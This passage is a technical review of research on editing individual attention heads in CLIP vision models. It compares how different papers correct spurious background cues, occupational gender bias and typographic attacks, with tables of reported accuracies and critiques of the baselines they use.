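| Ablate the background head | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Zero only its background direction | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Double the bird head | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

All three edits correct the answer. Ablating the background head also removes its information about the bird's shape, while zeroing one direction in its output keeps that information. For simplicity, this example assumes that the head's average output is zero. Doubling the bird head's output leaves the spurious cue in place but outweighs it, so this edit can work even if nobody has found the background head.

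Gandelsman and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues apply mean ablation to a head's direct contribution, so later heads still receive its original output. Gentile and colleagues remove a direction from the value-output matrix by setting its singular value to zero. Scaling the singular value instead shrinks or amplifies the direction. Both operations change the weights, so later layers receive the changed output. Gentile and colleagues use GPT-5-mini to identify, from the descriptions, which directions matter for the task.

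To strengthen class information, Yeo and colleagues ask GPT-4o to list visual differences between the two classes. For each difference, they encode the two phrases with CLIP, subtract one vector from the other, and scale the result to length 1. Each class head's output $z$ then becomes

$$z + \frac{\langle z, u\rangle}{\langle u, u\rangle}\, u ,$$

where $u$ is the vector for the difference. If $z$ is (3, 1) and $u$ is (1, 0), the result is (6, 1), so the edit doubles the part of the output that lies along $u$. They repeat this for every difference on the list, and overlapping differences amplify the same content more than once. The paper's example of a pair is "water background" and "land background", which would strengthen the very cue that the method tries to remove. The prompt itself asks for "true visual differences" between the birds.

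### Results on Waterbirds

Waterbirds combines photographs of birds from one dataset with land or water backgrounds from another. In all three papers below, the unedited ViT-L/14 has a worst-group accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing.

| Edit of ViT-L/14 | Gandelsman and colleagues | Yeo and colleagues | Gentile and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 44.5% | 47.9% |
| Random choice | 57.7% | 15.2% | 45.1% |
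| Ablate heads labelled by hand | 72.9% | 61.8% | 68.0% |
| Automatic choice, removal only | – | 51.8% | 70.6% |
| Automatic choice, removal and strengthening | – | 74.6% | – |
| The same, with predicted backgrounds | – | 75.5% | – |

The random rows come from different procedures. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated five random sets of ten heads and reported the best result, Gentile and colleagues averaged the results of five random choices of directions, and Yeo and colleagues applied both of their edits to random heads. The best of the five random ablations gained 10 points, so a lucky choice of heads can look like a successful correction.

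Results from different papers aren't comparable either. The scores for hand-labelled heads vary by 11 points, from 61.8% to 72.9%, although the unedited scores differ by less than 4. The people labelling the heads may have chosen different ones. Gentile and colleagues also recomputed the manual result with zero ablation instead of mean ablation, but that may not explain much, because Yeo and colleagues found no difference between the two. For ViT-H/14, even the unedited scores differ substantially, with 37.2% in the original study and 50.3% in Yeo and colleagues' paper.

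Whether Gentile and colleagues' automatic edit outperforms manual editing therefore depends on the baseline. It scores 70.6%, which is higher than the manual result in their own paper but lower than the one in the original study. In their paper, the automatic edit leads by 2.6 points in worst-group accuracy and 0.9 points in overall accuracy. They attribute this advantage to editing parts of a head instead of the whole head. However, GPT-5-mini chose the directions and people chose the heads, so the two methods differ in both what is edited and who selects it. Having GPT-5-mini choose whole heads from TextSpan's lists would separate the two effects.

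### Better identification or a stronger edit

Yeo and colleagues' method scored 12.8 points higher than hand labels in ViT-L/14, but the two were tested with different edits. The hand-labelled heads were only ablated, while Yeo and colleagues' method also strengthened the class heads. Their appendix reports the results of each edit alone, shown here as worst-group accuracy for all three model sizes.

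| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Ablate heads labelled by hand | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Ablate heads found automatically | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Strengthen class heads found automatically | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both automatic edits | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Strengthen the whole image vector | 45.6% | 45.2% | 42.8% |

With ablation alone, automatic and manual identification do about equally well in ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14, but automatic identification is 10 points worse in ViT-L/14. This is likely because the method selected only one spurious head there, L23H14. A person looking for backgrounds would probably skip that head, because its descriptions include "An image with dogs", "Majestic soaring birds" and "Picture with boats". They would instead choose several heads like L22H2, whose first description is "Urban park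 greenery". Ablating those heads removes more background information than ablating L23H14.

Strengthening the class heads therefore accounts for most of the advantage over hand labels. The choice of heads still matters, because applying the same strengthening to the whole image vector hardly helped ViT-L/14 and made the other two models worse. Strengthening the whole vector also strengthens the background's share. For the bird on land, doubling the bird head's contribution changes the total from −0.5 to 1, but doubling the whole sum changes it to −1.

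The automatic method is thus good at finding heads worth strengthening, but it has not been shown to do better than a person, since Yeo and colleagues report no results for strengthening heads chosen by hand. A person looking for bird heads could easily have picked L23H2, one of the class heads the method strengthens in ViT-L/14, because its descriptions include "Image showing prairie grouse" and "Image with a penguin".

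The result also depends on the differences that GPT-4o lists. Across three lists, worst-group accuracy averaged 74.4% in ViT-L/14 (standard deviation 2.9 points) and 66.7% in ViT-H/14 (standard deviation 5.5 points), so small differences between methods are uncertain. Ortho-Cali, which adjusts CLIP's text vectors and not the heads, reached 73.3% in ViT-L/14, 1.3 points below the full head edit, but only 18.1% in ViT-H/14.

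People with labelled training images can do better by training a small classifier on CLIP's output. One such method, JTT, gives extra weight to the kinds of image that the model often gets wrong, and it reached 81.6% with ViT-L/14. Adding the head edits raised this to 89.6%, so editing can also be combined with training.

### Gender and occupation

Yeo and colleagues also tested their method on generated images of men and women in 177 occupations, using 25 occupations to choose heads and the other 152 for testing. CLIP recognises male lawyers, for example, much more reliably than female ones. The table shows the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for the ten most biased occupations.

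| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Ablate heads labelled by hand | 42.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Ablate heads found automatically | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Strengthen class heads found automatically | 18.2 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Both automatic edits | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both edits, random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

The pattern is the same as on Waterbirds. With ablation alone, the automatically chosen heads come within 2 points of the manually chosen ones, and strengthening produces most of the further improvement. In ViT-H/14, applying both edits to random heads is only 6 points worse than applying them to the chosen heads.

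The improvement is much smaller over all the tested occupations. In ViT-L/14, the average difference falls from 12.9 points to 10.2 with hand labels and to 9.8 with both automatic edits. The difference also shrinks whether the model gets better at recognising female lawyers or worse at recognising male lawyers, so general damage to the model could explain some of the benefit of editing random heads.

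The full method has a similar advantage in retrieval for the ten most biased occupations. In ViT-L/14, gender skew among the top ten images fell from 40.5 to 34.3 with hand labels and to 20.4 with both automatic edits.

FairFace gives the fairest comparison between automatic and manual selection because its prompts describe people with words such as "evil" or "smart", so there are no classes to strengthen. Both methods therefore only ablate the gender heads they had chosen on the occupation images. They reduced skew by the same amount in ViT-B/16, from 31.3 to 16.8, and in ViT-L/14, from 30.1 to 26.2. In ViT-H/14, automatic selection lowered it from 13.3 to 12.0, while manual selection raised it slightly to 13.9. Automatic selection avoids the manual reading here, but improves the skew at most slightly compared with manual selection.

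Yeo and colleagues' search starts from the model's errors, which has the advantage of not needing a language model to name the cue behind them, although someone still has to suspect gender and supply the groups. Roboshot, another method in the comparison, has a language model list harmful concepts and removes them from the whole image vector. It narrowed the ViT-L/14 difference only from 54.7 to 52.6 points. Yeo and colleagues suspect that safety training kept the language model from naming gender as a cue for occupation.

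### When removing the right heads does harm

Removing a head may not help even if its label is correct. CounterAnimal contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual surroundings, such as a polar bear on snow, and in unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. The model chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Yeo and colleagues reused the background heads they had identified on Waterbirds and measured accuracy on the unusual images.

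| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 66.1% | 72.7% |
| Ablate heads labelled by hand | 52.6% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| Both automatic edits | 55.2% | 66.3% | 73.8% |

Ablating the hand-labelled heads made all three models worse, even though these images have misleading backgrounds. One possible reason is that backgrounds help to rule out wrong answers when there are many classes. Grass behind a polar bear is misleading, but it can still help a thousand-class model rule out kitchen equipment. The heads may also carry information about animals that their labels leave out.

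The automatic method avoided this loss but gained little. The 0.2 points in ViT-L/14 correspond to about 12 of 5,926 images. The method also used strengthening, for which Yeo and colleagues used the easy images to identify the classes CLIP confuses. They give no result for ablation alone, so ablating the automatically chosen heads might have done just as much harm without strengthening.

The paper also reports the gap in accuracy between the easy and the hard images. For ViT-L/14, accuracy on the hard images and the gap add up to 81.9% for every method, which suggests that all the gaps use the unedited model's accuracy on the easy images. If so, they don't show whether an edit harms recognition of animals in their usual surroundings, where the background should help.

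### Small gains from editing single directions

Gentile and colleagues gained much less from editing single directions on other tasks than they did on Waterbirds. In one experiment, they tried to make CLIP retrieve safe content by suppressing directions whose descriptions relate to nudity or violence. The search pool contained pairs of safe and unsafe items, and a search succeeded if the matching safe item was among the top ten results. Safe-CLIP is a version of OpenAI's CLIP trained to retrieve safe content.

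| Query | OpenCLIP, unedited | OpenCLIP, edited | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 75.1% | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| Safe image | 77.0% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| Unsafe text | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.3% |
| Unsafe image | 38.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

For unsafe queries, which matter most here, the edit improved results by 0.2 and 1.5 points, leaving the model far behind Safe-CLIP. Gentile and colleagues point out that the edited model beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but the unedited model does too. The effect may be small partly because the edit changes only the image encoder, so the vector for an unsafe caption stays the same. Consistent with this, text queries improved less than image queries.

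In another experiment, they tried to improve classification by rescaling each direction according to how similar its description is to the class names. The rescaling requires no images.

| Dataset | Unedited | Random rescaling | Rescaling by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 76.5% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| Aircraft | 36.6% | 36.3% | 36.9% |
| Textures | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.9% |

The gains are consistent but never exceed 1 point. ResiDual, which learns similar weights from labelled images, raised OpenCLIP's average accuracy on ten datasets by more than 20 points. The datasets differ, and ResiDual rescales directions in all layers, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that rescaling directions can improve accuracy substantially and that text descriptions are a poor guide to how much to rescale each one. For example, a direction with an unclear description may be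 much more useful for telling two flowers apart than one described as "petals".

### Heads that read text in images

A typographic attack misleads CLIP by adding written words to an image. For example, the model may classify a cat as a goose if someone puts the word "Goose" on the picture. Some heads specialise in letters, so an obvious defence is to find and suppress them.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, do this without reading any descriptions. They add words to 1,280 unlabelled images, so they know which patches contain text. For each head in the last fifth of the layers, they draw many random directions. They then calculate whether paying more attention to a given patch would increase the head's output along each direction. For patch $j$ and direction $u$, the effect is

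$$A_j \big( \langle v_j, u \rangle - \langle o, u \rangle \big) ,$$

where $A_j$ is the attention the patch receives, $v_j$ is the content the head takes from it, and $o$ is the head's current output. They set negative effects to zero and average the rest separately over patches with and without text. The score is the average for text patches divided by the sum of the two averages. Averages of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give a score of 0.75. They select a head if its mean score is more than one standard deviation above the mean for its layer.

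Liu and colleagues compare the random directions to lottery tickets, a few of which happen to match a concept. But the method may not need any winning tickets. Averaged over many random directions, the positive part of the effect is proportional to

$$A_j \, \lVert v_j - o \rVert ,$$

which is the attention a patch receives multiplied by how much its content differs from the head's output. The score takes a ratio before averaging, so this is only an approximation. It suggests that the method mainly finds heads that attend to the text and take something distinctive from it, whatever that is. It would also explain why the results hardly changed between random seeds in most tests.

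A head that responds to any high-contrast overlay could also get a high score, like the corner head in the X-ray study. Editing the selected heads gives better evidence than the score that they pass on what the words mean. Liu and colleagues make the class token attend only to itself in those heads, so it takes nothing from the patches. On RTA-100, a set of photographs with misleading words, ViT-L/14's accuracy on the objects rose from 54.6% to 68.9%, and the share of images it classified as the written word fell from 39.0% to 21.2%.

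In ViT-H/14, thresholds that selected 15 or 24 heads gave similar accuracy on RTA-100 (76.3% and 75.9%), while a threshold that selected only four gave 66.5%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 83.2% and 83.9%.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, by the same six authors, replaces the random directions with a sparse dictionary for each head. It uses the text score as well as a Clarity Score, which uses CLIP to measure how similar the images that activate a dictionary entry are. A "Siamese cat" entry gets a high Clarity Score because it activates on similar images, while an entry for a written word gets a low one because its images share only the writing. The table shows accuracy at recognizing the objects, averaged over five sizes of CLIP. The generated set consists of ImageNet images to which an image-editing model added text.

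| Method | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Clarity Score, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
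| Text score, adaptive | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

Defense-Prefix learns an addition to the text prompt from labelled examples. Dyslexify also edits heads, but it uses labelled images to choose them one at a time. The version in the table used fewer images. With the full set of images, its developers reported 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the three sets of photographs. Its result on PAINT is slightly better than either new score.

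The dictionaries don't seem to improve the text score. With random directions, Liu and colleagues reported averages of 71.7%, 78.7%, 74.7% and 77.0% on the same four tests, all slightly higher than with dictionaries. The two papers' unedited results nearly agree on three of the tests but differ by about 6 points on Disentangling, so the comparison on that test is unreliable. Finding the heads that read text apparently doesn't require describing what each direction in them encodes.

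Suppressing these heads on every image can also lower accuracy on images without any writing. The abstract of the dictionary paper reports a loss of up to 1% on clean images, which matches the average for the Clarity Score, but the largest model lost 2.9 points. The adaptive versions suppress a head only when its output is unusually large. For example, if the length of a head's output on clean images averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the edit applies only when the length exceeds 5.5. The adaptive version reduced the largest model's loss to 0.4 points. But with the text score, it reduced the average loss on clean images by only about 0.1 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

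The clean images test only object recognition, so they don't show what happens when someone needs CLIP to read a road sign. Adaptive suppression might not help there, because text the user wants CLIP to read may produce the same large output as an attack.

The defence also helps vision-language models much less. When Liu and colleagues zeroed the selected heads in the vision encoders of seven such models, accuracy on questions about objects in images with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. The language part of these models receives all the patch tokens, not just one class token, so the misleading text may reach it by other routes.

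### Removing heads without naming them

Removing heads can improve a model even without identifying the concepts they encode. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* searches for harmful heads using about 1,000 pairs of images and captions. Its first experiment took heads that each hurt retrieval in a Chinese version of CLIP and removed them together. Mean recall (the average success rate within the top 1, 5 and 10 results) rose from 79.9% to 82.5% on the images used to select the heads and from 81.1% to 82.6% on new ones.

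The researchers then searched for combinations of heads in two ways. The first uses a genetic algorithm, which represents each combination as a list with a one or zero for each head and repeatedly mixes and mutates the best lists. A list scores well if each caption is much closer to its own image than to the most similar wrong image. The second uses gradient descent to learn a gate for each head that controls how strongly to suppress it.

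The genetic version multiplies a head's attention on patches by 0.1 and then rescales all the weights to add up to one, so it doesn't remove the head completely. If the class token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to the patches, the patches still receive 0.29 after the edit. The table shows retrieval results, with mean recall for the first four rows and the success rate of the top result for the last two.

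| Test | Model | Unedited | Genetic search | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, text to image | ViT-L | 63.7% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| COCO, image to text | ViT-L | 77.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Flickr30k, text to image | ViT-L | 86.9% | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| Flickr30k, image to text | ViT-L | 94.9% | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| ReCoS, natural images | ViT-B | 74.8% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| ReCoS, other images | ViT-B | 17.1% | 14.6% | 14.3% |

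The researchers chose the heads using photographs from COCO, and retrieval also improved on photographs from Flickr30k and ReCoS. Retrieval got worse on images that aren't natural photographs. In one category, the success rate fell from 27.7% to 20.3% with the genetic search. The search didn't favor heads that help with such images, because they added little or nothing to the score on its 1,000 pairs.

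A label could have helped someone anticipate this problem. For instance, someone who saw that the search had removed a head for drawings would know to test the edited model on drawings. But the label "locations" wasn't enough to predict that ablating those heads would harm recognition of CounterAnimal's animals in unusual places. Labels can help in choosing tests for side effects, but the edited model still has to pass them.

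Head labels are also useful when there are no examples of the task. A search needs a score to optimise, such as recall on COCO, and would need new pairs for every new purpose. A user who knows which heads encode locations can try removing them without collecting any data. Where labelled examples exist, a search could optimise worst-group accuracy directly and might do as well as choosing heads by their labels. Running the genetic search on the Waterbirds validation images would show how much the head labels contribute to the correction.

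Some uses depend on knowing which concept a head encodes. Gandelsman and colleagues search for images that resemble a given one in a single property by comparing the output of just one head. The similarity between two images $I$ and $I'$ is $\langle c^{l,h}(I), c^{l,h}(I') \rangle$. A search with one of their pictures returns black-and-white objects when it uses a colour head and images of two objects when it uses a counting head. A search for heads that lower average recall wouldn't identify the colour head. The evidence consists of example images, with no measured success rate.
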